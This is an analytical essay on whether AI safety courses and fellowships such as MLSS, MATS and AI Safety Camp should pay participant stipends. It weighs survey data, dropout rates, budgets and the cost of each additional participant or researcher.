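# Whether AI safety training and research programs should pay participant stipends

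## What participant stipends are and which programs pay them

AI safety training and research programs are courses, bootcamps and fellowships for people who want to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some teach machine learning, the technique behind current AI systems, to beginners. In others, an established researcher mentors a newcomer through a few months of work that usually ends in a paper or a talk. Nonprofits and AI companies run most of these programs, outside the university degree system, and participants normally pay nothing to attend.

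A participant stipend is money a program pays its participants for living costs. Since 2022, programs have paid from nothing to $3,850 a week.

An employer pays a wage for work it wants done, while a stipend frees someone's time to learn or do research. The distinction has some legal significance. MATS, a research fellowship, tells participants in its *Frequently asked questions* to regard the money as a private grant for independent research and an educational seminar, on which they may owe tax at home. The highest stipends are harder to distinguish from wages. The AI company Anthropic requires its fellows to hold work authorization, sets them projects that match its own research priorities and adds benefits to the stipend. Its stipend of $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000 over a full year, which is within the $155,000 to $285,000 salary range at MATS's separate residency for independent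 researchers.

In-kind support is housing, meals, travel, office space or computing that the program pays for. It can cost more than the stipend. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, compared with a stipend of $6,400. But participants can't use a computing budget to pay rent, and free housing in Berkeley doesn't cover the rent of someone with a lease elsewhere. Some fellowships offer only in-kind support. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, for example, provides $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no living stipend.

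### Five programs

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization in Berkeley, California, advertised its ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with in-kind support for participants but no stipend. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Redwood held the first round in January 2022 and scheduled a second for that August. For three weeks, participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, rebuilding well-known neural networks from scratch. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) offered free travel, housing and food, plus the use of a ready-configured desktop computer. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* again offered travel, housing and food, with salaries only for teaching assistants.

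It still attracted many more applicants than Redwood Research had places for, and 28 people attended the first round. This is weak evidence about longer programs, because about two-thirds of the participants were students, who lose far less in earnings over three weeks in January than over a whole summer.

The Machine Learning Safety Scholars program (MLSS), which the Center for AI Safety ran from June 20 to August 19, 2022, paid a stipend but did not provide housing. Undergraduates worked from home for nine weeks, 30 to 40 hours a week, studying publicly available university lectures on machine learning and then a new course on safety. The stipend was $4,500, which the organizers described as comparable to pay for undergraduate research. It had a completion condition, a rule that a program pays some or all of the stipend only to those who finish the required work. Students with a conflict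 in the last week could skip the final project and receive $4,000. MLAB's second round overlapped with that week, so a student could in principle do eight weeks of MLSS and then three weeks of MLAB, which provided housing but no stipend.

MATS is a full-time research fellowship in Berkeley and London. It has 631 alumni. Each fellow works on a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet with a research manager. After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months that pays $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one.

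AI Safety Camp is part-time and online. A research lead, now called a "Project Lead", proposes a project, recruits a team and guides it for about three months. When the camp invited proposals for its January to April 2026 edition, the organizers had no money for stipends. They said that if they received a grant, they would pay only participants living in low-income countries. That would have been a targeted stipend, which a program offers only to some participants, based on stated need or a proxy for need such as country of residence.

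SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is also part-time and remote. It matches applicants with mentors for three-month projects and offered more than 130 of them in spring 2026. On an earlier website, the organizers told participants that they "aren't currently compensated", and SPAR's spring 2026 page, *Research program for AI risks*, still doesn't list a stipend among the benefits. The best posters and talks won a total of $7,000 in prizes the year before, and according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, a project can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses.

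### What the programs pay

Some full-time programs raised their stipends in 2026. MATS offered $5,000 a month for its autumn cohort and $6,400 a month for its winter one, an increase of 28%. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) advertised £11,000 for the summer 2026 session of LASR Labs, a London program in which small teams write a paper in 13 weeks. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists £15,000 for the summer of 2027. Remote programs can pay as well. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offered six people $12,000 each for eight weeks of full-time research from home. OpenAI (2026) promised a monthly stipend when it announced its Safety Fellowship but did not state the amount.

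Dividing each stipend by the expected hours gives a rough hourly rate, before tax and excluding in-kind support. For full-time programs that don't state their hours, the rate is based on 40 hours a week.

| Program | Dates | Hours a week | Stipend | Rough hourly rate | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | Jan. 2022; Aug.–Sept. 2022 (3 weeks each) | 40 or more | None | $0 | Yes |
| MLSS | June–Aug. 2022 (9 weeks) | 30–40 | $4,500 on completion | $12.50–$16.70 | No |
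| MATS, autumn | Sept. 28–Dec. 4, 2026 | Full-time | $5,000 a month | $31 | Yes |
| MATS, winter | Jan. 19–Apr. 10, 2027 | 40 | $1,600 a week | $40 | Yes |
| LASR Labs | July 20–Oct. 16, 2026 | Full-time | £11,000 | £21 | None listed |
| LASR Labs | June–Sept. 2027 (13 weeks) | Full-time | £15,000 | £29 | None listed |
| AIAF Fellowship | From Sept. 8, 2026 (8 weeks) | Full-time | $12,000 | $37.50 | No |
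| Astra Fellowship | 2026 (5 months) | Full-time | $8,400 a month | $48 | None listed |
| Anthropic Fellows | From July 20, 2026 (4 months) | 40 | $3,850 a week | $96 | None listed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Sept. 14, 2026–Feb. 5, 2027 | Not stated | Monthly, amount not stated | Unknown | None listed |
| AI Safety Camp | Jan.–Apr. 2026 | About 10 | None in 2026; $1,000–$1,500 in total when it pays | $0; $7–$11 when it pays | No |
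| SPAR | Feb. 16–May 16, 2026 | 5–20 | None | $0 | No |

The hourly rates overstate some of the gaps between programs. A MATS fellow on $40 an hour also gets housing and ten meals a week, so an Astra fellow on $48 who has to rent a room in Berkeley could easily have less left to spend.

Programs that require more hours are generally more likely to pay. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, by an applicant (yeedrag, 2025), lists 13 programs, of which all ten in-person ones are paid and all three online ones are unpaid. Location is probably not the reason, since MLSS and the AIAF Fellowship were remote and paid. They were also close to full-time, whereas AI Safety Camp and SPAR require hours that fit around a job or degree. MLAB was full-time but short, as is ARENA, a four- to five-week bootcamp in London. Larkin lists travel, accommodation and meals for ARENA,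 but no stipend. It is hard to learn much by comparing paid and unpaid programs, because the paid ones also require people to give up far more.

### Whom a stipend brings in

A person's minimum acceptable stipend is the lowest stipend at which they would take part in a program, and for some people it is zero. An additional participant is someone who takes part only because the program pays a stipend.

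Suppose a nine-week summer course admits three students. Ruth lives with her parents and would attend without a stipend. Tomas would have to give up a campus job that covers his rent, so he needs at least $3,000. Ines has an internship offer and would turn it down only for a stipend of at least $7,000. With no stipend, only Ruth attends. At $4,500 each, Ruth and Tomas attend and Ines takes the internship. The course spends $9,000 to add Tomas, and half of that goes to Ruth. At $7,000 each, all three attend, for a total of $21,000. The increase adds only Ines and costs another $12,000.

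If a program pays a stipend *s* to each of *N* participants, and *n* of them would have come without it, each additional participant (one who came because of the stipend) costs *s* × *N* / (*N* − *n*). This cost depends as much on the share of participants who are additional as on the size of the stipend. With a $4,500 stipend, it is $9,000 if half the participants are additional and $45,000 if a tenth are.

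A targeted stipend would be cheaper, since the course could pay Tomas and not Ruth. But nobody can directly observe the minimum stipend someone would accept, and Ruth has a reason to overstate hers.

If a program is full and Tomas takes a place that would otherwise have gone to the next person on the waiting list, the stipend does not increase the number of people trained. Its benefit is how much more Tomas goes on to contribute than that person would have.

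### What is in dispute

Supporters of stipends usually argue first that unpaid programs select partly for family money. A student who needs summer earnings to pay for the next year of college cannot take a nine-week unpaid course, however keen or able they are, and a parent with a mortgage is in a similar position.

They also argue that stipends strengthen commitment. A stipend lets participants drop other work and give the program their full attention, and making it conditional on completion gives them another reason to finish. The counterargument is that people who come without pay have already shown their commitment.

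Pay also affects who applies and who accepts an offer, which is called self-selection. A higher stipend may attract able people with good alternatives, like Ines, or people who mostly want the money. The two sides disagree about which effect is larger.

A related worry is that payment might weaken participants' motivation once they arrive. They might come to treat something they would have done for its own sake as a job, and do little more than the stipend requires. But payment might instead help their motivation by easing money worries and showing that somebody takes their work seriously.

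Stipends for 50 MATS fellows at the winter rate total $960,000, which could instead fund more places or more staff. Defenders of stipends reply that extra places are worth less if the best candidates cannot afford to take them.

### Selectivity and mentors in 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That figure comes from the author's unpublished research. The review also projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment under *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort. Unpaid part-time programs are easier to enter but still selective. SPAR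 accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, according to yeedrag.

With numbers like these, a well-known program can fill its places without a stipend, but it might still need one to attract the people it most wants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Those programs could add a strong participant without displacing anyone.

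Senior researchers are the scarcer resource. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a major bottleneck for technical organizations was the shortage of people able to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops. This weakens the simplest version of the cost argument, because money saved on stipends will not create more places if nobody is available to mentor the participants. Hiring research managers could help, although *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes them as particularly hard to find too.

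In November 2026, Anthropic opened applications for a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. It lasts six weeks to six months and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Few people at that stage of their careers would take part for little or no pay.

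## What surveys of paid participants show

The cost of attracting each additional participant with a stipend depends on how many participants would have come without one. MLSS, the summer course for undergraduates, asked its graduates about this in 2022, and MATS later asked its alumni.

### What MLSS graduates said

Over 450 people applied to MLSS, and the Center for AI Safety admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, surveyed the graduates and published the results in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. Most said they would not have taken part without the stipend. Five said money was their main motive, and nearly all said they were interested in learning about machine learning safety.

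Woodside concludes that the stipend allowed the program to graduate more than 30 motivated students who otherwise couldn't have done it. The survey answers don't quite support "couldn't", because a student who needs a summer job to pay rent would truthfully say he wouldn't have come without a stipend, but so would a student who would have taken an internship instead. Only the first student's situation supports the argument that unpaid programs select for people with family money.

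MLSS probably had more students like Tomas than like Ines, because the Center advertised it late. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (2022) set a deadline of May 31 for a course starting on June 20, and Woodside reports that many students had already made other plans for the summer. Most people with a good internship offer had presumably accepted it by then.

The stipend worked out at $500 a week, similar to what the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had previously paid. The organizers kept it fairly low to avoid attracting students who could already do research. They thought those students should, in most cases, be doing research instead of taking a beginners' course.

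When Woodside asked about the size of the stipend, 78% of graduates said it was about right. As he points out, they had enrolled knowing the amount. Anyone who thought $4,500 was far too little had stayed away. He would consider paying slightly more in future, but probably not much more.

### Dropouts and plagiarism

MLSS is also a test of the claim that stipends strengthen commitment, because the Center made payment conditional on finishing. At first, students had to pass every assignment, usually with a mark of at least 70%, but could resubmit failed work. They could skip the final project, but this reduced the stipend by $500, or one week's pay.

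About 40% of the students left anyway. Thirteen of the 41 dropouts gave personal, family or health reasons, and 12 wanted to spend the time on other things. Eight found the material harder or more time-consuming than they had expected, and eight had plagiarized. Fewer blamed work or school, or confusing messages from staff, and four never submitted the first assignment or contacted the organizers. Some gave more than one reason. Every student had ticked a box to confirm they were free 30 to 40 hours a week, but many told Woodside they had thought this was an exaggeration.

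It is hard to say how much the completion condition helped, because there was no unpaid group for comparison. Perhaps 60% would have left without it. But a promise of $4,500 wasn't enough to hold a group of students who had mostly shown an interest in the subject beforehand. Of the graduates, 90% had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The stipend also didn't get everyone to work full-time. Only 47% of graduates reported working more than 30 hours a week, the minimum the organizers had asked for, and 22% reported 20 or fewer.

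Women were significantly more likely to drop out. Woodside estimates their odds of doing so at 5.5 times those of men, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. He had to judge the students' gender himself because only graduates had reported theirs. Among the women, 20% left for personal, family or health reasons, compared with 9% of the men. A stipend can replace the income from a summer job, but it doesn't remove the need to care for a sick relative. An all-or-nothing payment is also riskier for someone whose summer is likely to be interrupted, since they may work for seven weeks and receive nothing. Woodside thinks he should have offered extensions more actively and followed up more with students who were falling behind, especially women.

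The organizers suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly a fifth of those admitted. At least two seem to have enrolled with no interest in the content, planning to plagiarize every assignment. The Center expelled them and paid them nothing. These two are the clearest evidence in either survey that a stipend can attract people who only want the money.

Students who were struggling with the assignments plagiarized more, and Woodside says it usually happens when people submit at the last minute. One student didn't seem to know the rules for programming assignments. Woodside was surprised that students from outside effective altruism were not significantly more likely to plagiarize than those within it.

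Woodside accepts that the stipend probably increased plagiarism because money was at stake. For struggling students, the condition attached to the stipend may have mattered more than the money itself. A student who is two assignments behind in the eighth week and cannot get an extension will lose $4,500 unless they catch up within days. Weekly payments would reduce the temptation to plagiarize, but the program would then pay people who later quit. The organizers eventually let students miss two assignments. Without this change, about six more students would probably not have graduated in time.

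He replies that the gains were much larger than the losses. He thinks the 30 or more graduates who could not otherwise have come easily outweigh the plagiarism, and that the five who came mainly for money were a small loss by comparison. He seems right about the direct costs. Catching plagiarists took staff time, but the ones the Center expelled received no stipend. The five money-motivated graduates may not have been a loss at all, since they did the same work as everyone else. What they did afterwards matters more, but a survey at graduation is too early to measure that.

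### The price of an additional graduate

The Center owed its 63 graduates at most $283,500 in stipends, because the full stipend was $4,500 and anyone who skipped the final project got less. If 30 of the graduates were additional, the cost was about $9,450 per additional graduate, a little over twice the stipend.

The result depends heavily on how far one trusts the graduates' answers:

| Additional graduates, out of 63 | Stipend cost per additional graduate |
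|---|---|
| 15 | $18,900 |
| 30 | $9,450 |
| 45 | $6,300 |

Even the $9,450 figure may make the stipend look better than it was. The Center turned away roughly 350 applicants. If half of all applicants had lost interest in an unpaid course, it could still have filled its places twice over. In that case, the stipend only let the Center enroll 30 students whom the organizers preferred to the next 30 on their list, and how much better those students were is unknown.

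The stipend money could also have gone to teaching, which is a more serious objection to the stipend than the plagiarism is. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) puts the budget for MLSS at $330,000, nearly all of which varies with the number of students. After stipends, between $47,000 and $78,000 is left for everything else, including teaching assistants. With the same budget, an unpaid MLSS could have taught at least four times as many people, if that many had wanted to come. Woodside found good teaching assistants easier to hire than he had expected, so the shortage of senior mentors that limits research fellowships was less of an obstacle here.

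The Center did not run MLSS again. In a 2023 analysis, it estimated how much useful safety research several student programs would eventually produce, measured in "quality-adjusted research years". One is roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling AI systems. The estimates per million dollars were 19 of these years for MLSS, 140 for a university student group, and 340 for stipends for undergraduates doing safety research.

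The program that did best in the model consisted almost entirely of stipends. MLSS did badly mainly because the Center assumed that it would barely change what its students later worked on. If that is true, the problem was what the Center was paying students to do, and a smaller stipend would not have fixed it. But the Center says the inputs were mostly quick guesses, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

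A much lighter course, the *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, replaced MLSS. In summer 2023, it took 5 to 10 hours a week for eight weeks and offered eligible students $500 on completion.

### How MATS cut its stipend

MATS asked its alumni a more useful question than whether they would have come unpaid. It asked for their minimum acceptable stipend. In summer 2023 its scholars, as it then called its fellows, were getting $40 an hour. The average minimum among the alumni who answered was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. 35% would have come for nothing, and the average among the rest was $3,486 a month, or $21.79 an hour. (These figures don't quite fit together, since 65% of $3,486 is $2,266, but the gap is too small to matter.)

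MATS then asked some of the alumni why their figures were so low. They mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, the free housing and food, and an expectation that moving into AI safety would mean low pay anyway. Many people at MATS were not giving up much income. Almost half of the winter 2023–24 scholars were students. When MATS asked that cohort what they would have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said taking classes, while 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment.

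For that winter, MATS cut the stipend to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. This was more than twice the average minimum and would have satisfied 85% of the alumni. MATS was short of money, and its mentors wanted more scholars than it could afford. It estimated that the lower rate let it accept about 18 more scholars.

That number looks too high. Even if stipends were the whole budget, cutting them by a quarter would free only a quarter of it, and a quarter of the cohort's 63 places is fewer than 16. MATS later told donors that each scholar it had added that winter cost $22,400. The cut saved $4,000 per scholar over a ten-week program, so an added scholar would have cost $26,400 at the old rate, and the same money would have paid for nine or ten fewer people. MATS may also have been counting savings outside those ten weeks.

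Even ten extra places are a good return for the first-choice scholars MATS seems to have lost. If MATS made offers to 100 people whose minimum stipends matched those of the alumni, 85 would accept at $30 an hour, and the other 15 places would go to people on the waiting list. At $40 an hour, all 100 would accept, but the stipends would cost $400,000 more. MATS would be paying about $26,700 for each additional first-choice scholar, which is more than the $22,400 it would need to add a new place.

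On these numbers, the higher rate makes sense only if getting a first-choice scholar instead of a replacement is worth more than having an extra scholar. This is possible, since MATS believes that most of its impact comes from the most promising applicants, and those applicants are also likely to have the best-paid alternatives. The survey gives the share of alumni who wanted more than $4,800, but it doesn't show whether they were the strongest researchers.

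MATS heard of one person who did not apply because of the lower rate. There is no way to tell how many others did the same without saying so. MATS has since raised its pay, and the $6,400 a month it offers for winter 2027 is again $40 an hour, not adjusted for inflation.

One alumnus who would have attended unpaid still saw some value in the stipend, because it showed applicants that MATS was "a serious programme that expects to get serious people". This makes the 35% figure harder to interpret. Some of those who say they would have come unpaid may be picturing the program they attended, whose stipends helped build its reputation and attract their peers. They might not have applied if MATS had never paid anyone.

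A later survey gave a similar result. In 2024 MATS collected answers from 72 alumni of its first four programs, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. (The report on that survey gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month. This is probably a slip, because it matches the reduced rate, and $40 an hour comes to about $6,400.)

The MATS and MLSS surveys roughly agree about paying nothing, though MATS's results can otherwise seem to contradict MLSS's. Most MLSS graduates said they would not have come unpaid, and 65% to 70% of MATS alumni said the same, even with free housing. The MATS survey is a reasonable argument for reducing stipends but a poor one for abolishing them.

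### Who is missing from the answers

Neither program could survey the people who never applied, who are the most important ones to ask. MATS acknowledged this when it cut the stipend, and added that it would be true at any stipend level. If a program pays $40 an hour, nobody who needs $50 will be among its alumni. The 85% who would have been satisfied with $4,800 are therefore 85% of the people who had already found MATS's terms acceptable. The share must be lower among all the people MATS might like to have, including engineers with mortgages, and could be much lower.

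The MLSS survey also leaves out students who dropped out. Every graduate answered, but graduates were only about 61% of the students who either finished or dropped out. Woodside collected the dropouts' reasons for leaving, and none of the reasons he lists is about the stipend. The stipend could still have played a part. Three dropouts cited work or school, and a stipend paid on completion doesn't cover rent during the program, so a student with no savings might have needed to find other work halfway through.

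MLSS achieved a 100% response rate by making the survey a condition of payment. Graduates filled it in anonymously, then confirmed on a separate, named form that they had done so, which should have made it safe to criticize the program. But they could also say the stipend had been essential without any consequence to themselves, and anyone who wanted future students to get one had a reason to say so.

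The MATS alumni may have erred in the other direction, because most of them valued the program they were looking back on. In the 2024 survey, 72% rated mentorship as either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Applicants will probably want more money if they have to give notice at work before learning how useful the program is. The survey's response rate was also only 46%, and people who were unhappy with MATS may have been less likely to reply.

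Free housing and food lower the answers further. The average of $2,160 a month comes from people who had both, and several gave this as a reason for naming a low figure. A program that provides neither would have to add the cost of rent and meals to that average, which could easily double it for participants in an expensive city.

A program could avoid hindsight by asking all applicants, before it makes any offers, how much they would need. It would also hear from people it later rejected and people who turned it down. But applicants who expect their answers to affect their stipends have the same reason as Ruth to overstate their needs, and those who think a low figure will help them get in have a reason to understate them.

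## What happened when programs paid little or nothing

Survey respondents were asked to imagine their program without a stipend, but AI Safety Camp has actually run with little or no stipend money, mostly because its funding kept running out.

### How AI Safety Camp cut its stipends

Some of AI Safety Camp's early grants came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Because the bankruptcy estate could demand that money back, the camp froze $255,000, including a year's pay for three staff. Its operations coordinator had to leave. For the ninth edition, in early 2024, the camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it could spend that grant only on stipends. The remaining organizers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, worked as volunteers while participants received stipends of about $900. They would surely have preferred to fund organizers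 instead of participants, since the camp can run without stipends but not without organizers. The edition still started with 130 participants in 26 projects.

The organizers drew up two budgets to raise money for the next program. The cheaper one came to $58,000, nearly all of it four months' pay for two people, with no stipends. They would get the teams started and then let them work on their own. The fuller budget was $313,000. It paid three organizers for six months and included $185,000 for stipends: $1,500 for each of 40 research leads and $1,000 for each of 125 team members. The stipends made that version about 2.4 times as expensive as the $128,000 it would have cost without them.

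The tenth edition, in early 2025, fell between the two. The camp spent $189,000, including $110,000 on salaries and $76,000 on stipends. Research leads could still claim $1,500, but team members could claim $1,000 only if they lived in low-income countries. The camp approved 42 requests and turned down 81.

Applications rose 65% that year, to 405, Ellen reports in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. The restriction clearly didn't leave the camp short of applicants, although some may not have known about it, and interest in AI safety was growing anyway.

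Ellen's fundraiser for the eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp (January to April 2026) had four targets: $15,000 to support ten projects informally, $40,000 for a proper edition with 25 projects, $70,000 for a third organizer and 35 projects, and $300,000 for stipends and 40 projects. It raised $45,115, which was too little for general stipends, and the camp went ahead with 27 public projects. The camp later received matched donations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and assigned part of them to stipends for people in low-income countries in its "upcoming edition". That seems to mean the eleventh, so the camp may have paid a few participants.

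AI Safety Camp's funding request for its twelfth edition no longer includes stipends. The camp is seeking up to $126,000 for organizers' salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. A team of five would share that $1,000, the same amount one member used to receive. Another $54,000 would give the camp some financial security and perhaps an extra organizer.

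### Are stipends the least useful part of the budget?

In January 2025, John Salter argued against stipends in a comment on Ellen's post *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (Remmelt, 2025). He wrote that it was tempting to think stipends made up more than 80% of the camp's costs and less than 20% of its benefit.

Linsefors largely agreed. She put stipends at 76% of the fully funded budget but not much more than 20% of the camp's value. They came last in the camp's funding priorities because they were its least cost-effective part. But she thought they could still be worth paying if a donor wanted to fund them. She thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably cost-effective, but that the money for everyone else's stipends would do more good if saved for future camps.

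Stipends make up $230,000 of the $300,000 target for the eleventh edition, or 76%. The share is so high partly because Ellen and his fellow organizer Robert Kralisch planned to pay themselves only $30,500 each. It was 59% in the earlier $313,000 budget and 40% of what the tenth edition actually spent. Stipends look more extravagant when organizers are paid little, but they are just as useful.

Linsefors's position is consistent, though it may sound contradictory. If $230,000 of stipends supplies a fifth of the camp's value, it is worth spending if the whole camp is worth more than $1.15 million, nearly four times its budget. The other $70,000 supplies the remaining four-fifths, so it is worth spending if the camp is worth more than $87,500. A donor who moderately likes the camp should therefore pay the organizers, and should pay for the stipends too only if they think the camp is excellent.

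Salter had also asked what participants would have been doing otherwise. Linsefors didn't answer that, though it matters more than the percentages.

One former participant, who had taken the stipend in the ninth edition, argued publicly that the camp should have kept the money for its own survival. He thought SPAR had shown that part-time research programs don't need stipends to succeed, and that an almost endless supply of motivated people early in their careers would join for free. He had asked for the stipend because he was waiting to hear about a grant for his salary, and he kept the $900 when the grant came through. He probably would have joined without the stipend, but the camp had no way of knowing that when it paid him.

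Ellen gives three reasons for paying. Stipends act as a commitment device, making it harder for participants to back out later. They let young researchers concentrate on the project instead of taking side jobs. By supporting participants' work, they also reduce the organizers' workload, so the organizers can host more projects.

Some direct testimony supports the second reason. Chris Leong, who led a project in a recent edition, wrote under Ellen's fundraiser that the stipend had eased his stress about money and helped him focus on the work. But he credited the weekly meetings, not the stipend, with keeping him accountable, and said they had several times pushed him to do something he would otherwise have put off. That fits with MLSS's high dropout rate despite its larger stipend.

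The point about the organizers' load is the weakest of the three. Under Ellen's targets, a third organizer would cost $30,000 and add ten projects ($3,000 each), while stipends would cost $230,000 and add five ($46,000 each). If the aim is to host more projects, the camp should hire another organizer. Tristan Williams, another research lead, donated $100 and said there was "reasonable doubt that stipends make sense", but he thought it obvious that the camp should get enough to pay its organizers.

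When money is short, the camp pays research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. Putting the leads first makes sense because each project has about five people, and a lead who drops out to earn money leaves the other four without guidance.

### Country as a stand-in for need

The former participant also doubted that the camp was paying the right people. He pointed out that a Cambridge student who struggles to buy groceries might get more out of $1,000 than a student in a poor country whose parents support them. Ellen replied that a handful of the 42 recipients had emailed to say money was tight, and guessed that the stipends were reaching people who could use them to focus.

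A student's country is a better guide to what $1,000 can buy than to how well off the student is, which I wouldn't expect it to predict well.

A stipend of less than $8 an hour is below the minimum wage in London or San Francisco, and few people there would give up a shift for it. Where ordinary jobs pay two or three dollars an hour, it can replace a side job. A stipend there is more likely to bring in someone who would not otherwise have taken part, or at least to let a participant put in more hours. Country of residence is also harder to misstate than financial need, which anyone can claim by ticking a box.

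The critic accepted that judging every request individually would take a lot of time. The camp might still be able to afford it. At its planning rate of $7,000 a month, an organizer costs about $44 an hour, so spending an hour on each of the 123 requests would cost roughly $5,400. That would be worth it if it moved six or more stipends from people who didn't need them to people who did. It is less clear how the organizer would use the hour, since comparing household finances across dozens of countries is guesswork even with the documents. A cheaper compromise would be to keep the country rule and reserve a few stipends for people in other countries who write to explain their situation.

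The 81 people whose stipend requests the camp turned down could provide better evidence about stipends than any of these arguments. Presumably many of them took part anyway. If they finished their projects about as often as the 42 who were paid, the stipend did little for commitment. The comparison would be imperfect, because the two groups lived in different countries and would have differed in other ways too, but MLSS had no unpaid group to compare.

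### SPAR and other unpaid programs

SPAR, the critic's main example, has grown. In 2024 it called itself a "volunteer research program" and expected 5 to 15 hours a week. For autumn 2025, it nearly doubled its projects to more than 80 and expected more than 200 mentees, but took 309, according to Kairos, which runs the program. In spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects, roughly three times as many as a year earlier.

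This shows that many people will start a part-time project without pay, and that many mentors will offer one, since the number of projects depends on them. It doesn't show how many mentees finish. In SPAR's *Mentor*, a 2025 recruitment notice, the organizers required a midterm and a final report from every project, so they should have a fair idea of how many teams finish. The completion rate would be a much better test of whether unpaid participants stay committed than the number who sign up.

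SPAR is part-time, though, so it doesn't show whether full-time programs should pay. It takes 10 hours a week for three months, or about 130 hours in total, while a ten-week fellowship takes about 400 hours and requires giving up a job. Tomas could do SPAR alongside his campus job and Ines alongside her internship, so both might well do it without a stipend.

People with much more to lose also join unpaid programs. Arcadia Impact runs an unpaid AI governance research fellowship for senior and mid-career professionals, who work 8 hours a week for 12 weeks. Anthropic's residency pays people of similar seniority very well. The programs differ in pay mostly because Arcadia's fellows can keep their salaries.

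Unpaid part-time programs still exclude some people. A parent with two jobs may not have ten free hours a week, and a $1,000 stipend won't free up many.

### What a new researcher costs

Whether stipends are worth the money also depends on how many participants go on to do safety research. AI Safety Camp paid the research firm Arb Research $10,000 to assess this. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

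Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions of the camp. Of these, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp but nothing before it. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all editions. Only 24 replied, and 4 of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate among all participants would be 1.6%.

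Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp and have friends in its community, so Arb was not a disinterested judge. Arb discloses this in the report and says that Sam Holton investigated independently, though the directors and the camp's organizers commented on the report before publication. Arb also gives Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp has produced. The publication counts are fairly objective, but deciding which 8 of the 21 had "plausibly" changed career because of the camp took judgment, which sympathy for the camp could have affected.

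Arb's cost figures don't separate out stipends, but the two annual totals it uses, $60,000 and $300,000, closely match the camp's budgets without and with them. It assumes 100 participants in each case, which gives four possible costs per new researcher:

| Annual cost | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (about the budget without stipends) | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 (about the budget with stipends) | $60,000 | $30,000 |

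Arb's headline range runs from the cheap camp at the low rate to the expensive camp at the high rate. Treating this as the range between an unpaid and a paid camp assumes that stipends and extra staff double the number of researchers. Even if they do, the extra $240,000 produces only five more researchers, at $48,000 each. If the extra spending doesn't increase the number, the expensive camp costs five times as much per researcher.

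Stipends look better in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 model, where those for undergraduates came out far ahead of the other student programs. But those stipends went to students who already had a research opportunity in machine learning safety. The Center calculated the benefit by comparing its guesses about the research students would do with and without the program. So the model assumes that the money changes what students do, which is what Salter and Linsefors were arguing about.

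In the comments on Arb's report, Holton tried to estimate the camp's value on the same scale. His first figure was 333 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars, close to the 340 for undergraduate stipends. Joel Becker pointed out that this ignored the Center's steep discount for future research and the low weight it gives to engineers. Holton cut the figure to about 75 and said that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that. Together, these changes would reduce the original estimate by almost nine-tenths, so it is not much help in deciding whether to pay someone $1,000.

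### How many extra researchers would justify the stipends

As a yardstick, Arb calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, pays people an average of $53,000 a year while they build up their research skills. If that is a fair price for one new researcher, the $185,000 of stipends in the camp's fuller budget would need to add about 3.5 researchers to be worth the money.

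At Arb's rates, a camp with 165 participants would produce only 8 to 17 researchers. To meet that threshold, stipends would have to be responsible for 42% of them at the low rate, or 21% at the high one. Linsefors's rough estimate of 20% of the value is slightly below even the 21%.

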